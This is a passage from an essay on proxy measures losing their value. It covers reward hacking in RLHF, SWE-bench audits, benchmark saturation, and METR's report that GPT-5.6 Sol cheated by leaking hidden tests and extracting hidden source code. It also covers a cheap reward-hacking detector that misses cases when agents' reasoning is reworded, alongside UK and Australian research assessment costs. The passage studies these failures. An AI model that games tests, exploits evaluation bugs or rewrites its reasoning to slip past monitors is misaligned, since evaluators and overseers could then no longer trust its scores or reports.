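*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest sign of cycling. The researchers trained a language model to reply to patients in counselling, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. They audited it with an external counselling benchmark that played no part in training. The benchmark score peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by step 200, while the reward kept rising. About 60% of replies came to begin with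 "Okay". In a separate experiment on creative writing, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

Baldo and colleagues then tried to repair the counselling reward model using what they had found. They added about 15,000 pairs to its original 30,000, with each new pair contrasting a good reply with one that showed a known bad habit. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on ordinary test pairs (78.6% versus 78.5%). When they trained the system on it, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the bad habits were new ones, as the treadmill view predicts.

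Their own method leaves the reward model unchanged and adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a language model reads a sample of replies, looks for habits the reward model seems to favour, and can add one penalty to the list. With these penalties, the benchmark score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. In creative writing, the score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5, compared with 58.9 and 54.8 without penalties. Frequent small corrections raised the peak and slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

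Baldo and colleagues tried the failed repair for only one round on one task, so the result can't show whether a third or fourth reward model would have done better. The process also differed from the one Wolf and colleagues studied, because no judge compared the new replies. Baldo and colleagues chose as good replies those that triggered none of the known penalties and scored in the top quarter on the old reward model. A reply that exploited an unnoticed flaw could meet both requirements, and the new reward model would then learn to prefer it.

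## What successive AI benchmarks show

A counselling benchmark that played no part in training showed Baldo and colleagues that their repaired reward model had failed. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and developers use it to compare AI systems. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that companies also advertise their scores and buyers use them to choose products. The score then becomes a proxy that developers have good reason to raise, and when people stop trusting the benchmark, somebody publishes another.

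People replace benchmarks for three reasons, only one of which is gaming. Suppose a benchmark contains 100 software bugs, and an old system scores 60 while a new one scores 95. The new system may really be able to fix 95 bugs, in which case developers need harder ones. Or it may be no better than the old one but have seen the answers to another 35 during training, which is gaming even if nobody intended it. The third possibility is that the test is faulty. If 20 of the 100 checks reject correct fixes, a system that fixes every bug correctly scores only 80. A score of 95 would then be suspicious, because at least 15 of the passes would be on tasks where a correct fix fails.

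### SWE-bench and its two replacements

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. Each task is based on a problem that someone reported and a programmer fixed in one of 12 open-source projects. The model gets the report and the old code, and writes a change. It passes if the change satisfies hidden tests, which check that the problem is fixed and that everything else still works.

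The first replacement was meant to correct faults that could make scores too low. Some hidden tests rejected correct fixes, some reports left out what the tests required, and some tests failed depending on how the computer was set up. OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, and in August 2024 it released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, only six points higher than six months earlier. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not reliably solve. At least six engineers checked each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description didn't mention. In another, the tests checked for fixes to three problems, although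 the description covered only one.

The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* says 59.4% of the whole benchmark is faulty, but that figure applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited. That makes 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the 500. If no honest solution could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, which might explain why progress had slowed. The true ceiling could be higher, because OpenAI calls these tasks "extremely difficult or impossible" and some may be passable, or lower, because it did not audit the other 362.

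Models sometimes passed such tasks anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One needed a parameter called `edit_only` that the report did not mention, but GPT-5.2's written reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or the exact wording of some reports. Reproducing a fix does not prove that a model relies on memory when it solves the task, but OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen in training. The projects are public and many AI developers train on public code, so models could be trained on the tasks without anybody trying to cheat.

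OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) had introduced it the previous September in *SWE-Bench Pro*. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, and some tasks could take a professional days. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, its designers tried to prevent memorisation by using private code from start-ups and public code under licences they expected to deter companies from training on it. They also had experts rewrite the reports and list the requirements, so that the instructions covered what the tests checked. The best model at launch, GPT-5, solved 23.3%.

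Within eight months, the best score on Pro's 731 public tasks had reached 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a second audit, from July 2026. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the public set), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Many had the same faults as the tasks in Verified. Others had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro five months after making it.

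The leading model must have passed many of the broken tasks. Its score of 80.3% means 587 passes, but the agents judged only 531 tasks sound, so at least 56 of the passes were on broken tasks. By the engineers' count, at least 105 were. Lax tests explain some of these passes, since they were the main fault in about 30 tasks according to the agents and 69 according to the engineers. For the other passes, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement, remembered the fix or looked it up.

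The analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its coding index in June 2026 after finding that models had copied solutions from the projects' own change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The firm replaced Pro with a test called DeepSWE, which changed the ranking. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored 31 on Pro but between 64 and 84 on the other tests in the index. After the switch, its overall score rose from 65 to 76, which put it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8, with 73.

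OpenAI therefore had a commercial interest in how people judged these benchmarks. The Decoder had noted in February that calling a benchmark contaminated can cast doubt on rivals' scores. Ganhotra adds that OpenAI published the results of both audits but not its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't check the audits.

OpenAI has not named a successor to Pro. It wants experienced programmers to write new tasks for testing models instead of taking them from project histories. Ganhotra argues that every published score should come with an audit trail showing how the tasks were checked, which requirements were hidden, how leaks were handled, and how the system scored on the cleanest tasks. Companies increasingly report scores on their own benchmarks. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal coding test, up from 68.5% for the previous model, but disclosed nothing about the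 test's contents.

### Saturation in sixty benchmarks

Even a sound benchmark with no leaks stops being useful for comparison once the best systems all get about the same score. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this kind of saturation in 60 text benchmarks, using the index

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}.$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the standard error of their difference. $S$ is near 1 when the top five systems' scores are too close to tell apart.

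Akhtar and colleagues found that 29 of the 60 benchmarks had an $S$ of at least 0.7, which they class as high saturation. That number depends heavily on how they estimate the standard error. They use the square root of the number of tasks instead of the full number, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results. Suppose the best system scores 81% on 500 tasks and the fifth-best scores 78%. The 500 tasks count as about 22, so the standard error is 12 points and $S$ is 0.94. If all 500 tasks counted, the standard error would be 2.6 points and $S$ would be 0.25. When they repeated the analysis counting every task, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, although the benchmarks' order changed little.

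The study casts doubt on some popular ways of making a benchmark last. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as those with fixed choices. Keeping the test questions private also made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions, too few to rule out a benefit. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the index depends on the standard error, which is smaller when there are more tasks. High saturation was somewhat more common in benchmarks over five years old (55%) than in those under two (43%), though this difference could be due to chance.

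The index uses only scores, so it rises whether systems have mastered the tasks or memorised them. Akhtar and colleagues regard saturation as a problem only when it does not reflect mastery. Counting saturated benchmarks therefore can't show how common gaming is.

Benchmarks written by experts seemed to take longer to saturate than others of the same age. Akhtar and colleagues cite the example of ARC-AGI, which was still unsaturated after years of use when they collected their scores.

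### ARC-AGI and FrontierMath

The ARC-AGI benchmark has changed format to get closer to a particular idea of intelligence. François Chollet published the first version in 2019 and argued that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system learns new skills, rather than the number of skills it already has. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, kept the grids and made the rules harder. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player must discover the goal as well as how to reach it.

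A system could score almost perfectly on the coloured grids and still be much worse than people at learning an unfamiliar game. Unlike the grids, the new format can expose this weakness.

A score on games like these also depends on the harness, the software that passes what happens in the game to the model and carries out the model's moves. A buyer gets the model and its software together, whereas a researcher comparing models wants to hold everything else constant. A better harness adds real ability if it improves the model's performance on long tasks in general, but it amounts to gaming if it helps only with these games and so raises only the score.

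FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics problems, had faults of a different kind. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) presents a corrected edition, released after errors were found in 42% of all the problems. Correcting a wrong answer key can raise a system's score without any change in ability, because correct solutions had been marked wrong. When the hardest tier opened in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of it. QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on the corrected edition in September 2026, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated. The corrections made the scores more trustworthy, but the hardest tier could distinguish the best systems for only about three more months.

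### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

A new benchmark can be harder than the old one without being closer to the goal. For SWE-bench, the goal is code that a project can use, and the project's maintainers, the programmers who accept or reject changes, decide whether it can. Hidden tests check whether code works but not whether it is readable or documented.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, has compared the two standards twice. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the hidden tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's researchers examined 15 of its solutions by hand and judged that the projects could not have accepted any of them without more work. Only four of the 15 had passed the hidden tests, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of the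 four also had poor documentation. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of these four usable, compared with an average of 1.3 hours for a maintainer to do one of the 18 tasks from scratch.

In the second study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 changes written by five models, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. Because maintainers disagree with one another, they also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of those. METR counted that 68% as a score of 100%, so a model would score 50% if they accepted 34% of its changes.

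After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still 24 percentage points below the automated ones on average, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor style, but others broke code elsewhere in the project or failed to solve the problem. This result isn't comparable with the first study's, in which no change was acceptable. Human solutions to the tasks in the second study changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the first, and METR told the maintainers in the second study to overlook missing tests.

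METR stresses that the models had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments. Better instructions might also fix many of the style problems. The gap is therefore more useful for interpreting a score than for predicting what the models could eventually do.

One part of the study seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit. METR also had the maintainers review 31 changes that had *failed* the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected an acceptable change. OpenAI found 82 tasks with faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass. This may be partly because OpenAI looked only at tasks that o3 often failed. The studies also used different standards. OpenAI's engineers asked whether the tests would reject working code, but maintainers may reject such code because it is badly written.

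If developers were improving test scores at the expense of everything else, the gap between the automated scores and the maintainers' scores should grow with each new model. It grew by 9.6 points a year, but with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available at release, it grew by 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of growth. METR also noticed improvements that the test scores did not reflect. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 differed from Claude Opus 4 mainly in writing better code.

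### Three time horizons for one model

METR's best-known measure, a model's time horizon, isn't capped at 100%. METR times people on a set of software tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model's chance of success falls to 50%. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives horizons of about four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

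Although the scale has no upper limit, how far it can measure reliably depends on how hard the tasks are. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few that could show its limits, so its horizon could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. METR had revised the tasks only that January. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on the new set, and most fell within the margins of error of the old estimates. The revision had kept the measure consistent, but new models were soon too capable for the revised tasks to measure precisely.

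In June, gaming made the measure even harder to interpret. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. METR defines cheating as any attempt to score better by exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol revealed the contents of the hidden tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

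METR's estimate of Sol's horizon depended on what it did with these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The estimates differ so much because they depend most on the longest tasks, and there are few of those. Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails two and cheats on six. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those six tasks are left out, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The first method puts the task length at which the model succeeds half the time below the length of these tasks, and the third puts it above. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the longest tasks take people about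 a day, so a horizon of 270 hours is an extrapolation far beyond any task METR tested.

Counting cheating as failure, METR's usual practice, assumes that Sol could not have solved the tasks it cheated on honestly, but a model may cheat on a solvable task because cheating is quicker. Leaving those attempts out assumes that the remaining tasks are representative, but Sol may have cheated mostly on the hard ones. The true figure could be lower than even 11.3 hours, because any cheating that METR missed still counts as success.

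METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. OpenAI supplied some of those scores and had to approve the report before publication, though METR says this review did not change its conclusions. METR notes that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so the test itself may cause some of the cheating.

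### Scores and usefulness at work

When developers moved from Verified to Pro, the best scores fell from over 70% to about 23%, much like the drops in the school-test sawtooth. But the school district's old and new tests both reported grade equivalents, so the drop there was evidence of how far the old scores could be trusted. Pro was deliberately made harder than Verified, so the drop between them does not show how much of the Verified score came from memory.

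A better check is whether higher scores go with more useful work, and the evidence is mixed. In an early-2025 trial that METR describes, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI, when the best models could solve 40% to 52% of the tasks in Verified. Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes that OpenAI accepted into the public code of Codex between April 2025 and June 2026. A small but growing share of contributors' working days produced changes that would have taken an experienced programmer over 24 hours without AI. This suggests that AI has become more useful to these programmers. But AI models supplied the time estimates, and a large change is not necessarily valuable.

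The writer Ramez Naam believes that benchmark results and real work are diverging. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he takes OpenAI's figures on how its staff use AI and compares the length of task that models complete 80% of the time with forecasts based on benchmark trends. From June to October 2026, that length grew much more slowly than forecast. This is evidence against extrapolating from benchmark scores, but it doesn't show that AI has stopped becoming more useful, since it can improve every month and still fall short of a steep forecast.

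Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks behind those trends are too unrealistic to support such forecasts. He quotes METR's own list of differences from real work, including that software scores every task, no task involves working with others, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. These features also make the tasks easy to score and repeat, so a replacement without them would lose some of the old measure's advantages.

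The coding benchmarks have gone through something like a cycle, in which each replacement was informative for a while and then lost people's trust. This cycle is in the quality of the measurements, while the systems themselves have kept improving. Nobody has shown whether the gap between test scores and usable code has closed, levelled off or reopened. That would take the same kind of expert review for each benchmark. If maintainers accepted half of the changes that pass on Verified, 70% on Pro and 85% on its successor, the benchmarks would be converging on the maintainers' standard. The first of these figures comes from METR, and the other two are hypothetical. Even a full series would not show how much the benchmarks had contributed to the improvement, because developers train each model with many kinds of feedback and more computing power than the last.

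METR's newest test covers more of what the earlier ones left out. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents results from an updated set of tasks. The update adds much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models continued to improve exponentially on some of the abilities tested. But when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have had little time to train for these tasks, so the results are like those from the first weeks of a new pay scheme in the call centre, before the agents have adapted.

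## What each new signal costs to produce

METR's staff had to read the models' evaluation designs to find that none was useful, and reading takes far longer than running an automatic check. The optimist's first premise was about the effort it takes to fake a signal, but evaluators also have to put effort into producing it. A replacement that makes cheating harder often makes measurement more work too, so the optimist needs the effort of faking to rise faster than the effort of evaluating.

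Suppose the call centre manager tries one measure after another, and each costs twice as much to run as the last: £1 per agent a week, then £2, then £4. If faking them takes £2, £6 and £18 worth of effort, the third measure makes it pointless to cheat for a bonus of £15. Now suppose the cost of faking rises by only half each time, to £2, £3 and £4.50. Faking doesn't cost more than £15 until the sixth measure, which costs £32 per agent a week to run, more than twice the bonus.

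### A stopping rule

Even a sequence of proxies that converges on the goal can cost too much to finish. In this example, each replacement halves the gap between proxy and goal but costs twice as much as the one before. Costs are in thousands of pounds.

| Replacement | Gap before | Gap after | Cost | Cost per point removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 4 | 0.4 |
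| 3 | 10 | 5 | 8 | 1.6 |

Suppose that closing one point of the gap is worth £1,000 over the life of a measure. Replacements 1 and 2 cost less than that per point, so they pay for themselves. Replacement 3 would cost £8,000 and remove five points, worth only £5,000, so the manager stops at a gap of 10. In general, if a point is worth $v$, and replacement $k$ costs $c_k$ and reduces the gap from $g_{k-1}$ to $g_k$, it is worth making only if

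$$v > \frac{c_k}{g_{k-1}-g_k}.$$

In the example, the right side is $4^k/40$, which quadruples with each replacement, so a point must be worth four times as much for the final gap to halve. At £4,000 a point the manager would stop at a gap of 5, and at £16,000 a point, at 2.5. More replacements could bring the gap arbitrarily close to zero, but at any fixed value per point the manager would stop while some gap remained.

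This happens even if replacements don't get more expensive. If each one cost £2,000, the cost per point would still double each time, because each replacement removes half as many points as the last. A manager willing to pay up to £1,000 a point would stop when the gap reached 2.5 points. Continuing indefinitely makes sense only if the cost of a replacement falls at least as fast as the gap.

The value of a replacement also depends on how long agents take to game it. If a point is worth £1,000 a year, replacement 3 pays for itself after about 19 months, so it is worth buying if it lasts five years but not if agents learn to game it within one. Faster gaming can therefore leave a larger permanent gap, even if every new measure would have been better than the last.

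The rule accounts for only the next step, so it can also stop too early in a job like surgery, where most of the benefit comes from covering the last few tasks.

### British research assessment since 2008

Every few years, the UK's funding bodies have expert panels grade universities' research, and they use the grades to distribute about £2 billion a year. This grading exercise was called the Research Assessment Exercise (RAE) in 2008 and the Research Excellence Framework (REF) in 2014 and 2021. The costs in the table come from two Times Higher Education articles, *REF 2014 cost almost £250 million* (2015) and *Cost of REF doubled to £471 million for 2021 exercise* (2023), and the staff numbers come from UKRI's *New Future Research Assessment Programme reports published*. The last column divides cost by staff numbers, without adjusting for inflation.

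| Exercise | Estimated cost | Researchers submitted | Cost per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAE 2008 | £66 million | – | – |
| REF 2014 | £246 million | 52,000 | £4,700 |
| REF 2021 | £471 million | 76,000 | £6,200 |

The 2008 figure may be too low. Wonkhe, a higher education website, puts the cost per institution at about £1 million in 2008, £2 million in 2014 and £3 million in 2021. If 157 institutions took part in 2008, as they did in 2021, the total for 2008 would be about £157 million, and the cost would have risen by just over half by 2014 rather than almost fourfold.

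REF 2014 was also the first assessment to cover the effects of research on the economy and society, according to WiredGov's *Understanding the costs of the REF*. Universities spent about £230 million on it, including £55 million on statements about this impact. For 2021, Times Higher Education gives £454 million, including £141 million on impact. Impact statements thus account for nearly two-fifths of the increase.

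Universities also submitted 46% more staff in 2021. UKRI, the national research funding agency, attributes most of the increase in cost to this wider scope and warns that a change in method makes the two exercises hard to compare. It estimates that universities' costs rose by about 50%, although the published totals imply that they nearly doubled. The cost per researcher hardly changed according to UKRI's estimate, but rose by about a third according to the published totals. The total cost clearly rose as the assessment grew, but it is less clear whether the cost per researcher did.

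REF 2021 cost 3% to 4% of the funding that depends on it, compared with about 12% for grants to individual projects. In the cost study, only 21% of institutions said the exercise was poor value. Wonkhe argues that some of the spending is useful in itself, because preparing a submission makes universities think about how they support their researchers.

The stopping rule, however, depends on what the *extra* spending achieved, which an average cost can't show. The official announcement about REF 2014 said its results showed that research had improved across the board, but those results are the proxy. Without an audit measure of research quality, nobody can calculate the cost of each point by which the gap narrowed.

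In 2021 the funding bodies spent £17 million directly, less than 4% of the total, while universities spent £430 million preparing their submissions. An evaluator who pays only part of the cost may keep replacing measures for too long. If the call centre manager paid a tenth of the costs, four replacements would look worthwhile instead of two, even though the fourth would cost £16,000 in total and gain £2,500.

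The funding bodies try to limit what universities spend. UKRI expected nearly £100 million in savings in the next exercise, REF 2029, from changes such as taking staff data from an existing national record and asking for fewer impact case studies. But earlier efforts to contain the cost didn't stop it rising between 2014 and 2021, and REF 2029 may cost much more than £471 million, according to the University of Bristol's *Report reveals potential of AI to help UK Higher Education sector assess*.

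The organisers of REF 2029 paused the exercise in September 2025 and resumed it that December with simpler rules. In their announcement, they promised a lower burden but gave no figure. They also allocated 20% of the marks to "strategy, people and research environment", which covers how universities support good research. According to Cross in *Clear and collaborative REF 2029*, testing an earlier version of that part took 18 months and involved 40 institutions and 170 panel members.

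The trial found only a few statistics that would allow fair comparisons without placing a "significant burden" on universities, some of which couldn't reconstruct past data. The organisers therefore expect to rely mainly on written statements, which are easier to collect than statistics but also easier to fake. In Times Higher Education's *Fears over ‘polishing’ of REF statements spark audit calls*, a professor says that statistics would be easy to audit, whereas universities may embellish statements and use AI to polish them until they all sound alike. Simon Green, who sat on a panel in the trial, thinks it would be "very difficult" to uphold a complaint about a misleading statement.

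### Australia stops measuring

Australia decided that its national research assessment was no longer worth the cost. It introduced Excellence in Research for Australia (ERA) in 2010 and ran the last round in 2018. Margaret Sheil, who had overseen ERA's launch, later led a government review that covered its future. In Times Higher Education's *‘Mother of ERA’ set to pull plug on research assessment exercise* (2023), she says the effort was producing "diminishing returns". Most respondents to her review said that ERA had served its purpose and no longer justified the expense.

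Sheil thought ERA might have survived if the government had used it to allocate money, as originally planned. Its designers had included enough checks to justify funding decisions, such as making sure that each publication counted towards the right university. Universities kept paying the full cost of those checks, although the results were less valuable because they served only as a benchmark and a guide to reputation.

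Small additions can also make a measure take more work to complete. Sheil introduced a statement in which grant applicants could explain career breaks, such as maternity leave. People kept asking to add to it, and it eventually covered so many activities that applications became longer and more complicated.

The government discontinued ERA in 2023. By May 2025 it had not responded to a recommendation for a successor, according to the Research on Research Institute (2025). This doesn't show that the gap had become small. Universities may dislike outside assessment whatever its value. Sheil's review had also hinted before the consultation that it would recommend scrapping ERA, and she accepted that this may have influenced the responses.

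### The price of testing AI systems

Testing the best AI models is becoming more expensive even though computing is getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined the prices of AI models from April 2024 to November 2025 with the amount of text each model read and wrote during three benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) and a set of competition mathematics problems. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year, but the cost of running the highest-scoring model rose by a factor of 3 to 18.

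Both can be true because the best models use much more computing per question. If the price of computing falls to a tenth but the next improvement needs a hundred times as much computing, the test costs ten times as much. A test that costs $100 today would cost $900 in two years at the lower rate and $32,400 at the higher rate.

Some runs of SWE-bench Verified already cost thousands of dollars, although the average cost has stayed about the same. Gundlach and colleagues also cite a cost of about $3,000 per task when OpenAI ran its o3 model on ARC-AGI in an expensive setting. Small academic groups struggle to pay these costs, so private firms do more of the testing and publish only part of their data. As a result, fewer outsiders can audit developers' claims.

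These are the costs of running an existing test on a better model, not of building a replacement test. The falling prices help evaluators who want to check whether a cheap model has reached last year's standard. The estimated fall for SWE-bench Verified is very uncertain because few models had usable price data, and the results are consistent with no fall at all.

On GPQA-Diamond, scores rose only about half as fast once Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the test constant. They recommend that evaluators publish this cost with the score, because the score alone doesn't show whether a model is more efficient or does more computing. Publishing the cost would add very little expense.

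The cost of human labour is harder to reduce. METR's time horizons depend on timing people, and METR has few measured times for long tasks. At £50 an hour, timing three people on a four-minute task, about GPT-4's horizon, takes 12 minutes of work and costs £10. Timing three people on a 12-hour task, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, takes 36 hours and costs £1,800.

Expert labelling also adds up. OpenAI had at least six engineers check each of 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which took at least 828 reviews and covered just over a quarter of the benchmark. Checking all 500 tasks as thoroughly would have taken at least 3,000. A replacement benchmark needs the same checks before anyone has reason to trust it.

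In the iterated training experiment, keeping every past comparison worked best, but Wolf and colleagues note that the computation needed to train the reward model each round then grows linearly with the number of rounds. With 1,000 new comparisons a round, the reward models process 1,000 comparisons in round one and 4,000 in round four, for a total of 10,000 over four rounds. If each model learned only from the latest data, the total would be 4,000. Over ten rounds, the totals would be 55,000 and 10,000.

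Later rounds therefore cost more while achieving less, as in the call centre example. Training on a fixed-size sample kept the cost constant but worked less well. Combining the scores of several reward models requires running all of them at once, although averaging their parameters into a single model avoids this. Using human labellers instead of a model would also have added wages to the cost of every round.

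### Cheaper evaluators

AI can also reduce the cost of evaluation, which would let people keep replacing proxies for longer. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small detector, with about 14 million parameters, to recognise when AI agents cheat on command-line tasks. Training took 15 hours on a laptop. They compared the detector with GPT-5.4, a much larger language model, acting as a judge.

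On the same 442 records, the detector gave a random case of cheating a higher suspicion score than a random honest case 96.5% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the judge. When each was allowed to wrongly flag 5% of the honest cases, the detector caught 91% of the cheating and the judge caught 71%. Belenky and colleagues estimate that the judge costs about a cent per record and the detector about a ten-thousandth of a cent. The estimate is rough, and the detector's figure covers only electricity, not the laptop or the labelled examples.

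A cheap detector can also select records for a more expensive check. Suppose 1% of a million records involve cheating. Running the judge on all million records would cost $10,000. At the rates above, the detector would flag about 9,100 cases of cheating and 49,500 honest ones, and the judge could review those for under $600. The detector would miss the other 900 cases of cheating, so the judge would not review them.

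The detector cut the cost of evaluating by a factor of about ten thousand, but it is easy to fool because it relies heavily on what an agent writes about its reasoning. When Belenky and colleagues had another model reword that reasoning in 30 previously caught cases, the detector missed seven of them. With the reasoning removed, the detector ranked a cheating case above an honest one only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A version trained without the reasoning reached 76%.

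As with an ensemble of reward models, a second evaluator helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If each misses 20% of cheating, only 4% gets past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but 20% does when they miss the same cases. Belenky and colleagues tested whether the detector and the judge relied on the same evidence by deleting the two actions that most influenced the detector. The judge's success at ranking fell from 95.1% to 93.0%, compared with 94.9% after deleting two random actions. They conclude that both use the same signal, although the difference between targeted and random deletion disappeared when they deleted five actions.

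They also combined the main detector with the version trained without the reasoning. The main detector caught 143 of the 167 cases of cheating, and the second found only seven more while adding 43 false alarms. Both detectors have the same design and come from the same data, so a less similar evaluator might have added more.

These tests compare evaluators with each other, but an evaluator may also share the errors of the system it judges. Shared errors could explain why AI agents found fewer broken tasks than human engineers did in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro. Most of the difference was in tests that were too lax, and an AI reviewer that accepts an incomplete fix as correct will miss that a test should have rejected it. But the agents may just have classified the faults differently, and the audit didn't test whether they made the same mistakes as the models evaluated on the benchmark.

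British universities already use generative AI to prepare for REF 2029, and some use it to score their own research. The University of Bristol report, which covered 16 institutions, suggests that wider use could save a great deal of time and money but would also bring new rules and paperwork. In its survey of nearly 400 staff, between 54% and 75% strongly opposed using AI, depending on the part of the process. If the panels used the same tools as the universities, automation would lower the cost of the assessment but also make it easier to game, because a university could rewrite its submission until the tool gave it a high score.

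Automating REF assessment could save money now but make later audits harder and more expensive. Wonkhe's *Before we automate REF there are three issues we need to talk* warns that if panel members do less close reading, there may be too few experts by the 2030s or 2040s to verify the AI's conclusions.

UKRI also funds individual projects, and it wants to halve the time it takes to process applications by 2031. Innovate UK's *UKRI modernises grant assessment for the age of AI* describes measures that begin in October 2026, including interviews for riskier awards. Interviews cost more but make it harder for applicants to rely on AI-written text. UKRI will also test AI assessment by comparing its results on past applications with the decisions people made at the time.

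That comparison takes little work, but it measures agreement with earlier panels, including any preference they had for polished writing, rather than the quality of the research. The applicants also weren't writing for an AI reader, so the trial can't show how well the AI would judge applications written to impress it. Comparing its verdicts with how the funded projects turned out would test it against something closer to the quality of the research, but UKRI would have to wait years for some of the results and, like the bank, would have none for the applications it rejected.
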